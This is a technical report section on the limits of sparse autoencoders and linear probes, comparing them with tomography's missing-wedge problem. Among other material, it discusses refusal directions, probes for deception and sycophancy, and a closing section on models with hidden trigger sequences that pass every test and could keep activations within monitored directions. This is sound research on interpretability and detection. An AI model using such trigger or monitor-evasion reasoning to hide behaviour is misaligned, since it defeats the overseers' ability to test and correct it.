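GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, and a typical dictionary for them has 16,384 latents, so D has a null space of at least 15,616 dimensions. A huge range of latent values therefore gives the same reconstruction, and the sparsity rule selects among them. An autoencoder also has to learn D, whereas a microscope's geometry fixes the matrix A in advance. Quite different dictionaries can fit the same activations.

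### Cats, dogs and animals

Suppose a model's activations have two entries, (1, 0) for text about cats and (1, 1) for text about dogs. Two dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Latents for cat text | Latents for dog text | Penalty for dog text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1) | Animal 1 | Animal 1, dog 1 | 2 |
| "Cat" (1, 0) and "dog" (0.71, 0.71) | Cat 1 | Dog 1.41 | 1.41 |

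The penalty favours the second dictionary, as would a limit of one active latent. That choice is right if the model represents cats and dogs separately, but wrong if later layers read "animal" from the first entry and "dog" from the second. The activations would be the same in either case.

More text about cats and dogs would not settle the matter, but different text might. If text about toy dogs gave (0, 1), the second dictionary could reconstruct it only with a negative amount of "cat", which ReLU rules out.

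A sparse autoencoder can learn a latent that seems to represent animals in general but doesn't activate on dogs, a problem called absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains that training penalises one latent for a combination of properties less than separate latents for each. It also describes a remedy, the Matryoshka autoencoder, in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct activations without help from the rest. A general latent in that part then has to cover dogs, even if a specialised latent elsewhere also does. In the model Gemma-2-2B, this reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, while the variance explained (the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces) fell by two percentage points. But the nesting is another prior, which assumes that concepts form a hierarchy. It brought no clear advantage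 in board-game models, where researchers knew the true features.

### Features missing from the training data

Suppose each activation is a sum of features, h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where the amounts aᵢ vary from text to text. If a₂ is zero throughout the training data, f₂ has no effect on the loss, so the autoencoder can't learn it. Rare features have only a small effect, because leaving out a feature that appears in a fraction p of activations with strength a adds at most about pa² to the average error. At equal strength, a feature that is a thousand times rarer has a thousandth of the influence on training.

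The 2024 interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gave an early demonstration using the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. It compared two autoencoders for the small model Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.

On chat text, the web-text autoencoder explained 75% of the variance and the chat autoencoder 81%. The gap was much larger for refusal. The web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than one latent from the chat autoencoder did. This may be because harmful requests are rare in web text, so a latent for them would hardly reduce the loss.

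The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better even when its activations came from the base model, before chat training. But the study trained only one autoencoder for each combination of text and model, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The refusal direction is also a difference between averages and may blend several features.

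Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found a similar contrast in larger models. They trained autoencoders on web text for six base models and applied them to chat models processing chat text. The unexplained variance rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points. But in Gemma-2-2B, the best combination of 64 refusal-related latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length, compared with about 3% for 64 random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions. The refusal test used only web-text autoencoders, so it confirms the gap but doesn't show that training on chat data would close it.

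As evidence on the remedy, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2025 study by Makelov and colleagues, which used the task about John and Mary in GPT-2 Small. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did better on three causal tests than ones trained on general text. The researchers also tuned the task-specific autoencoders more thoroughly, which may explain part of the advantage.

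### Which latents recur

Even with the same model and data, the latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the seed, which sets its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual latents reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. The study trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 activations, using the same data in the same order each time. It counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. Latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs were called stable, and those that reappeared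 in at most 5% were called unstable. About half the latents were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable.

Removing stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They removed more of the unstable latents because those were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The damage was averaged over ordinary text, though, so a latent that hardly affects the average could still matter for a rare behaviour.

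Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar phrases.

More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and about 8% remained after 10 billion tokens. Changing the sparsity rule had a larger effect:

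| Type of autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

All these autoencoders were trained on the same activations, so how often latents recur depends partly on the prior. High stability is therefore weak evidence that latents match the model's features, since every run might learn "cat" and "dog" even if the model uses "animal" and "dog".

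Match rates from different studies are hard to compare. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched across seeds, under a stricter rule that required two latents to be each other's closest match. The rule may not explain the whole gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches when they allowed each latent only one partner.

### The same plane with different directions

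Unstable latents are not necessarily noise. Suppose the activations in some plane all have length 1 and point equally often in six directions, 60° apart. One dictionary has latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Any two latents in the same dictionary add up to the direction halfway between them. For example, the latents at 0° and 120° add up to the direction at 60°. Each dictionary therefore reconstructs three of the six activations with one latent and the other three with two.

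Rotating the plane by 60° turns one dictionary into the other and leaves the data unchanged, so both have the same loss, and the seed determines which one training finds. The closest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of 0.5, below the 0.7 threshold for a match, so no latent from one reappears in the other even though both cover exactly the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but together they covered a similar subspace in each run.

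In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also fitted those of other runs well. But this region is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Knowing that a feature lies in such a large region does little to identify it. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

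### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur in other runs. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the small model Pythia-70m, using three seeds for each of three values of k. They counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256.

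At k = 256, 69% of the latents never activated. That doesn't fully explain the collapse, because even among latents that activated at least 100 times in testing, only about 16% were stable. An overly loose sparsity limit may also have contributed. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 entries, so a dictionary with latents in both directions along any 512 perpendicular axes could reconstruct every activation with at most 512 active latents. At k = 512, the limit would therefore not favour any set of axes over another, and k = 256 is already half that value.

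At k = 64, a classifier that used six statistics from one run predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Activation frequency alone reached only 0.610. These scores exclude latents that reappeared in just one of the other two runs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

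Crowded latents were more likely to recur, which surprised Lim and colleagues because they had expected crowded regions to leave more freedom to choose different directions. These regions may contain important concepts to which every run devotes many latents. It may also be that in a crowded region, some latent from another run is nearly always close enough to count as a match.

They tested the second explanation by checking whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-closest latent, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matches therefore seem genuine, although two latents can be active on the same tokens without playing the same causal role. All the runs also used the same data order, which probably made their latents easier to match.

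### Random networks and random directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which tokens activated the latent. In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a control where a token received new random numbers every time it appeared.

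A random network can preserve structure that was already in the text. If the input is Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active. An autoencoder may therefore recover real structure in the text that the network never learned.

Heap and colleagues did find that latents in deeper layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random networks most latents even there responded to only one or a few. The paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its new title makes it clearer that the problem lies with the metrics.

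Later work shows that other measures can tell trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random version of GPT-2, descriptions of the latents still scored well, but few latents were stable. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in the entries of activations, without an autoencoder. It found none of the 175 features it tested for in random versions of two models, and 11 in a random version of a third.

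Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's answers, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary training.

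However, a direction that meets this condition can still learn a lot, because it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting point. When the directions were fixed, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for targeted changes from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore helps, but the usual scores can't show that they are the model's own.

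### Tests with known features

To check directly whether autoencoders recover the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations with 100 entries each from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. The most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. An autoencoder can therefore recover the true features if its prior suits the data, but the variance explained doesn't show whether it has.

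*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made the test more realistic by using 16,384 features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Each latent was scored on how well it detected its closest feature, using F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms (1 is perfect). The best autoencoders reached about 0.88. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to separate.

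Better reconstruction sometimes came with worse latents. An autoencoder that chose its latents one at a time explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, this autoencoder explained even more variance and matched the features less well. Strengthening the correlations between features also raised the variance explained but slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier evidence that autoencoders merge correlated features into one latent.

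Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders rather than in the assumption that features are directions. Their experiment shows that autoencoders can fail even when this assumption is true. But they built the assumption into the data, so the experiment can't show how often the assumption fails in real models. They also gave the autoencoders only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. That forced the autoencoders to omit or merge some features, whatever their sparsity rule.

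## How far can wider coverage reduce the error, and how can the rest be bounded?

Wider coverage can remove much of the error, as long as the new measurements differ in kind from the old ones. Researchers can also bound what remains, but only by assuming something about the part they haven't measured.

### More tilt axes

After recording one tilt series, a microscopist can turn the specimen by 90° in its own plane and record a second. As Messaoudi, Boudier and colleagues (2007) describe in *TomoJ*, this dual-axis method leaves a wave unmeasured only if it lies in the missing wedges of both series. The two wedges overlap in a pyramid above and below the centre of Fourier space. Further series at other rotations reduce the pyramid to a cone. Conical tilting, in which the microscopist holds the specimen at one steep tilt and turns it in its own plane between images, also leaves a cone.

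For a maximum tilt a, the unmeasured share of Fourier space is 1 − a/90° for the wedge, (2/π) arcsin(cos² a) for the pyramid and 1 − sin a for the cone. The table gives these shares for a = 60° and the apparent height of a thin round filament lying flat in the slab, calculated from the elongation formula.

| Scheme | Unmeasured share | Apparent height of the filament, relative to its width |
|---|---|---|
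| One axis | 33% | 1.55 if it lies along the axis, unknown if it lies across it |
| Two axes | 16% | 1.55 along either axis, 1.86 on the diagonal |
| Cone | 13% | 1.55 in every direction |

The second axis helps most with filaments that lie across the first, which a single series handles worst. These filaments lie along the second axis, so the second series records their height. But none of these schemes records waves that vary only through the slab's thickness, so a horizontal membrane stays invisible.

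### The cost in dose

In theory, splitting the same total dose across two series loses no statistical significance. Tuijtel and colleagues cite the dose-fractionation theorem, under which the significance of each point in a reconstruction depends on the total dose and not on the number of images that share it. However, the theorem assumes perfect alignment, and fainter images are harder to align. Galaz-Montoya and Ludtke warn that alignment becomes more of a problem when two or more series share the dose.

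Diebolder, Faas and colleagues (2015), in *Conical fourier shell correlation applied to electron tomograms*, compared single-axis and dual-axis series at the same total dose. They adapted the Fourier shell correlation, which compares the waves in two reconstructions made from separate halves of the data. The resolution is set by the finest waves on which the two reconstructions still match. They compared only the waves inside a cone, which gives a separate resolution for each direction.

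Tilting about two axes made the resolution more even in the plane perpendicular to the beam. It also removed the peaks of high resolution along the tilt axis, so some of the evenness may have come from losing detail where the single-axis series was best. That may be why microscope makers chose a single axis. *Bringing Structure to Cell Biology with Cryo-Electron Tomography* (Young and Villa, 2023) reports that the Titan Krios microscope could originally tilt about two axes, but radiation damage cancelled the advantage, and newer models have a more stable single-axis holder.

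Conical tilting has a different drawback: the beam takes a longer path through the specimen in every image. But *Limiting factors in single particle cryo electron tomography* explains that this scheme spreads the dose most evenly over Fourier space, whereas the others repeatedly expose the waves along their tilt axes.

A frozen specimen cannot tolerate enough electrons to show fine detail in a single molecule, however the dose is divided among views. *Cryomicroscopy in situ* considers a molecule 300 ångströms across. Resolving it to 10 ångströms in all directions would take 94 views at about 200 electrons per square ångström each. The total would be almost 19,000 electrons per square ångström, nearly 200 times what the specimen tolerates.

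With a sturdier specimen, researchers can measure the missing angles and see what the incomplete data left out. *Investigating the missing-wedge problem in small-angle X-ray scattering tensor tomography* (2024) reports doing this with a piece of human bone, using a technique that maps how strongly each point scatters X-rays in each direction. The apparatus could tilt the bone by only 45°, so the researchers remounted it in a new orientation, measured it again and combined the two incomplete data sets into a complete one.

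Reconstructions from partial data differed from the complete one as expected from the missing wedges, but the average scattering at each point, and how strongly it depended on direction, changed relatively little. It is therefore worth checking whether the quantity of interest depends on the missing part before using a partial reconstruction. The researchers also used the beam directions alone to calculate a quality factor that predicts where the reconstruction will be poor.

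### Averaging copies

When a cell contains many copies of a structure, averaging them fills the wedge without extra dose. The software cuts out a small volume around each copy, rotates the volumes into a common orientation and averages them, so a wave missing from one copy is usually present in others. With tilts of ±60°, a randomly oriented copy has a one-in-three chance of lacking any given wave. The chance that five copies all lack it is 0.4%, and for ten copies it is about 1 in 59,000. In practice, averages use hundreds or thousands of copies, mainly to reduce noise.

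The alignment has to allow for the wedge, or the software may line up the wedges, which point the same way throughout a tomogram, instead of the structures. Förster reports that alignment was considerably more accurate when the similarity score used only the measured waves. A raw tomogram rarely shows reliable detail finer than about 5 nanometres, but Young and Villa cite an averaged ribosome with detail down to 0.34 nanometres.

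*Pillar data-acquisition strategies for cryo-electron tomography of beam-sensitive biological samples* points out that averaging often isn't possible, because the objects may be rare, differ in structure or mostly lie in the same orientation. Averaging also assumes that the copies are identical. If one vesicle in ten had a gap at the same place, the average would show a continuous membrane there at 90% strength. For one-of-a-kind objects, the paper simulates cutting the specimen into a pillar, which is about equally thick from every side and so avoids the slab's problem at steep tilts.

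### Molecules that all lie the same way

Preferred orientation is a common problem in single-particle electron microscopy, where researchers freeze many copies of a purified molecule in a thin film of water and usually photograph each copy once. For many kinds of molecule, the copies stick to the surface of the film with the same side up. Seen from above, they differ only by a rotation in the plane of the film, so all their images fill nearly the same plane of Fourier space.

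Tilting the film achieves conical tilting, because the copies of the molecule still have every possible rotation in the plane of the film and together give a full cone of views. Each molecule still receives the dose of only one image. The remaining drawbacks are thicker ice and more movement under the beam. Tilting by 60° worsened the resolution only from 2.1 to 2.2 ångströms for a large virus shell, but from 2.6 to 3.3 for a small protein.

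The sampling compensation factor measures how evenly a set of views covers Fourier space. It is the harmonic mean of the number of measurements in each direction, divided by the ordinary mean. Even coverage gives 1, and poorly covered directions lower the factor sharply. For example, if half the directions have 19 measurements and the other half have 1, the harmonic mean is 1.9 and the ordinary mean is 10, so the factor is 0.19.

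Untilted images of bacterial RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, gave a factor of about 0.4 and a map too stretched for anyone to fit an atomic model. Software predicted that a 51° tilt would raise the factor to 0.81, but the result was about 0.7, and even 60° gave only 0.78. The prediction was probably too high because it relied on orientations estimated from the untilted images. Some of those orientations were wrong, which made the original coverage look better than it was. The map from the 60° images was still good enough to show how the enzyme binds an artificial building block of RNA.

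Researchers can also change how the molecules are oriented. *Overcoming Preferred Orientation in Cryo-EM With Ultrasonic Excitation During Vitrification* reports that ultrasound, used to shake the film during freezing, detached molecules from the surface, which improved both the sampling factor and the resolution.

Measures of directional resolution can mislead if they mix coverage with the shape of the object. *Cryo-EM Map Anisotropy Can Be Attenuated by Map Post-Processing* tested several existing measures on a simulated influenza protein map that had equal resolution in all directions, and they still indicated uneven resolution. The sampling factor avoids this problem because it depends only on the views.

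### Which directions a set of prompts excites

For a linear probe, the covariance of the activations provides a similar measure of coverage. Put the activations for n prompts into the rows of a matrix H, after subtracting their average, and let y be the list of labels. Training looks for weights w such that Hw is close to y, which has the same form as Ax = b in tomography. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the activations along one of them. The corresponding singular value of H is √(nλᵢ). In ordinary least squares, the standard error of the probe's weight in that direction is

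noise / √(nλᵢ)

The list of eigenvalues, or spectrum, therefore shows which parts of the probe the prompts determine well. If λᵢ is zero, the prompts contain no information about the corresponding weight, however many prompts there are.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and another has 0.0001. The standard error of the weight on the second is 100 times larger, and matching the first would take 10,000 times as many prompts of the same kind. Suppose instead that 1% of the original prompts are replaced with a new kind that has a variance of 1 along the second direction. If both kinds have the same average there, the variance rises to about 0.0101 and the standard error falls by a factor of ten. Getting the same reduction with the old kind would take about 100 times as many prompts.

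The same calculation can flag an unusual input without any labels. In the negation example, affirmative statements had activations of ±(g + s), where g represents truth and s reverses on negated statements. The two are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.2. Within the plane of g and s, affirmative statements vary only along g + s, but a true negated statement, g − s, has 97% of its squared length perpendicular to that direction. A researcher who didn't know that negation was the cause could still see that the probe had no basis for scoring this statement. In a real model, almost every new text would have some unmeasured part, so researchers should compare the size of that part with its size in fresh prompts of the original kind.

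A direction's variance doesn't show whether it matters to the model, as the dormant unit in the patching example illustrated. A change in meaning may also not appear in the spectrum. If new prompts excite the same directions as the old ones but reverse how those directions relate to the label, coverage looks complete but the probe fails.

### Testing on whole domains

Detecting such a reversal takes labelled examples from a new domain. Holding out each domain in turn can reveal it, as can transfer tests between conditions, like those that showed the circuits for rare and common words to be mostly interchangeable. The usual random split can't, because it puts some examples from every domain in both the training and test sets.

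When researchers hold out whole domains, the number of domains matters more than the number of examples. Suppose that a probe passes on all ten held-out domains, and that these are independent random draws from the domains where it will be used. A probe that fails on 26% of domains would still have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of passing all ten, so ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26% at the usual 95% level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take passes on 59 domains with no failures. Adding thousands of examples to each domain would make the ten results more precise but leave the limit at 26%.

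Even this calculation is optimistic, because researchers choose domains they have thought of and can label. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues argue that if changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests, the experiment supports a claim about the conditions tested, but not about new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

### Controls with randomised networks

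A control with random weights, like the 100 randomised copies of BERT, instead tests whether a result depends on anything the network has learned. If all 100 copies score lower than the trained network, the p-value is 1/101, or about 1%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that randomising the whole network is a weak control. It suggests more specific ones, such as randomising a single block, rotating a representation at random, or using checkpoints saved partway through training. For example, if a probe works just as well after one block's weights are randomised, its accuracy is not evidence about what that block learned.

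These controls do not widen coverage, because the trained and random networks process the same prompts. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could beat every random network and still reverse its predictions on negated ones. The paper therefore separates two problems. Randomised controls help when a test measures something other than what the researcher claims, such as when a probe can read some information from a network and a paper claims that the network computes it. They can't settle which of several explanations is right when all of them fit equally well.

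### Probes in persona coordinates

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to improve transfer by limiting which directions a probe can use. They started from the view that a language model behaves according to the character, or persona, it infers it should play. If so, directions that separate deceptive characters from honest ones might generalise better than directions learned from one dataset of lies.

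The researchers asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer ten questions as each of 16 characters: eight deceptive (such as a spin doctor), seven honest (such as a fact checker), and a default assistant. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. Principal component analysis found the main directions along which these vectors differed, and the first cleanly separated deceptive from honest characters. The researchers built a second set of directions for sycophancy in the same way.

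Each restricted probe takes only an activation's dot products with the first three directions as input, so it has three weights and a constant, while an ordinary probe for this model has 3,072 weights. Both kinds were trained on one dataset and tested on another, using five datasets about deception and five about sycophancy. The restricted probes did better on most pairs of different datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Some scores fell, mostly when the training and test examples came from the same dataset or when transfer was already strong. A set of directions that combined both behaviours also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy. Results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were broadly similar.

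The method widens coverage a little, since the character prompts are new measurements, but most of its effect probably comes from a stronger prior. The probe can't learn features outside the three directions, which excludes misleading features of one dataset but also useful ones, and this would explain the losses within datasets. Having fewer weights could also reduce overfitting on its own, so Mahadik and Skapars included controls that used a random subspace or the main directions of the datasets themselves.

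The individual gains are uncertain because some test sets are small. One contains only 22 examples, so an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.1. Adding more characters did not steadily improve the results. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether these groups reflect distinct states in the model or their method of building the directions.

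### How large can a hallucination be?

Transfer tests measure errors on domains that researchers have labelled. Where no ground truth exists, a theory of hallucinations in imaging offers another approach, which is to ask how different the possible answers are. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, start with a set M of objects that count as realistic. The measurement of an object x is y = f(x) + e, where f describes the instrument and the noise e is always smaller than some known ε. The feasible set is then

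F(y) = all x in M for which ‖f(x) − y‖ < ε

Its diameter is the largest distance between any two objects in it. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements.

If two feasible objects are a distance d apart, any reconstruction must be at least d/2 from one of them, so no method can have a worst-case error below half the diameter of the feasible set. The error also has an upper limit if the reconstruction is realistic (it belongs to M) and consistent (it fits the data to within the noise). The reconstruction and the true object are then both in the feasible set, so the error can't exceed the set's full diameter.

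In the four-pixel image, each row and column adds up to 1, and there is no noise. If densities can't be negative, the feasible images range from two particles on one diagonal to two particles on the other. These extremes differ by 1 in each of the four pixels, so the diameter of the feasible set is √4 = 2. The grey square halfway between them is wrong by at most 1, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. If only the densities 0 and 1 are realistic, the grey square is ruled out, and a realistic method must return one of the extremes, which may be wrong by 2.

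Iagaru and colleagues also prove that a consistent method can hallucinate a detail only if it changes the measurements by at most 2ε, since otherwise the false and true versions couldn't both fit. Another of their theorems shows that if a method is realistic and consistent and returns a single answer or a narrow range, then for any positive size below half the diameter, it hallucinates a detail of that size for some object in the feasible set. The paper calls this inevitable, but the theorem doesn't show how often such objects occur. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that return a wide range of answers, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly advises reporting every explanation that ties for the best fit.

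To estimate the diameter, the researchers take a collection of realistic examples and calculate what the instrument would record for each. For a given measurement, they keep the examples that match it to within the noise and take the distance between the two furthest apart. With more examples, this estimate approaches the true diameter from below. A large estimate therefore proves that the measurement is ambiguous, but a small one doesn't rule out ambiguity.

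The convergence proof also assumes that the sampling could eventually reach every part of M. If it never reaches some region, Iagaru and colleagues suggest removing that region from M. The theorem then holds, but only because the objects in that region no longer count as possible. If the collection contained no vesicles with gaps, the estimate could be zero even though the tilt series can't rule out a gap.

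One of their experiments, in which they trained networks to sharpen blurred images of handwritten digits, shows how much the estimate depends on the examples. The blurring has a null space, but without noise the estimated kernel size was zero, because no two digits in the collection had exactly the same blurred version. A network trained without noise reconstructed 100 test digits almost perfectly. Adding noise made more digits compatible with the same blurred image, and hallucinations became more common. For the MRI scans, the original collection rarely contained an example that matched a new measurement, and the method can't draw a conclusion without one.

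When f is linear, a researcher can check one suspicious detail without finding a match. If a vesicle appears closed, the researcher could paste in a gap, remove the part of the change that the tilt series would have recorded, and look at the result. If it still looks like a real vesicle with a gap, the data can't exclude one. If it doesn't, the reconstruction is probably right about the membrane. This check relies on the researcher's judgement of what looks realistic, and it only tests details the researcher thinks to paste in.

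### A bound for a linear probe

For a linear probe, one can calculate the feasible set exactly instead of sampling it. The following bound, derived for this report, assumes that the correct score for an activation h is a dot product w·h and that the length of w has a known limit, here 1.

Split w into a measured part, in the directions along which the training activations vary, and an unmeasured part at right angles to them. Split h in the same way. The score is then

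w·h = (measured part of w)·(measured part of h) + (unmeasured part of w)·(unmeasured part of h)

Suppose the training data determine the measured part of w exactly, and its length is 0.8. By Pythagoras' theorem, the unmeasured part has length at most √(1² − 0.8²) = 0.6. If the unmeasured part of a new activation has length 0.5, the last term changes the score by at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in either direction. If the measured parts give a score of 0.4, the correct score must be positive, because it lies between 0.1 and 0.7, but if they give 0.2, the range is −0.1 to 0.5 and the sign is uncertain.

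The bound can't be made tighter without another assumption, because the unmeasured part of w could point in exactly the same direction as the unmeasured part of h, or in the opposite direction. Errors in the measured part of w widen the bound. If those errors could be as large as 0.05 and the measured part of h has length 3, the uncertainty grows to about 0.48.

The negation example shows what the bound adds to an ordinary probe score. Let the correct score be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Then g, which has length 1, scores every statement correctly. Affirmative statements determine only the part of g along g + s. That part has length 0.64, so the unmeasured part of g has length at most 0.77. A true negated statement has an unmeasured part of length 1.54. Its measured part gives a score of −0.18, which would classify it as false, but this score could be off by up to 0.77 ×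 1.54 = 1.18. The correct score could be anything from −1.36 to 1.00, a range that includes the true value, 1, at its upper end, so the probe score is no basis for calling the statement false.

If the researcher had assumed a length limit of 0.9, the range would have been −1.15 to 0.79, which excludes the correct score. The affirmative statements fit either limit equally well. The length of a trained probe can't justify a limit, because it depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. A researcher could estimate a limit from probes trained on many domains, but that assumes the next domain will resemble those domains.

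The bound also fails if the correct score isn't linear. Suppose the score contains an extra term 4u², where u is the activation's coordinate along an unmeasured direction. On the original prompts u is always zero, so the term doesn't change any score in the training data. For the new activation with u = 0.5, the term adds 1 to the score, which is more than three times the bound.

### Behaviour outside every tested domain

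No such bound covers behaviour that appears only on inputs unlike any that researchers have tested. Suppose someone has trained a model to behave normally unless the prompt contains a certain sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences. A billion random prompts of 1,000 tokens each would have roughly a 3 in a trillion chance of including the one that triggers the behaviour.

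A model with a hidden trigger sequence could give the same outputs as a harmless model on every prompt without that sequence. If no test prompt contains it, the difference between the two models is in the null space of the tests, and its size has no limit unless researchers assume one. They could assume that similar inputs produce similar behaviour, but a hidden trigger is designed to violate that assumption.

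Monitoring the unmeasured part of each activation might detect the trigger when someone uses it. But the trigger could change the model's behaviour while keeping the activation within directions that ordinary prompts excite. The unmeasured part would then be small and the range of possible scores narrow, but the score could still be wrong.
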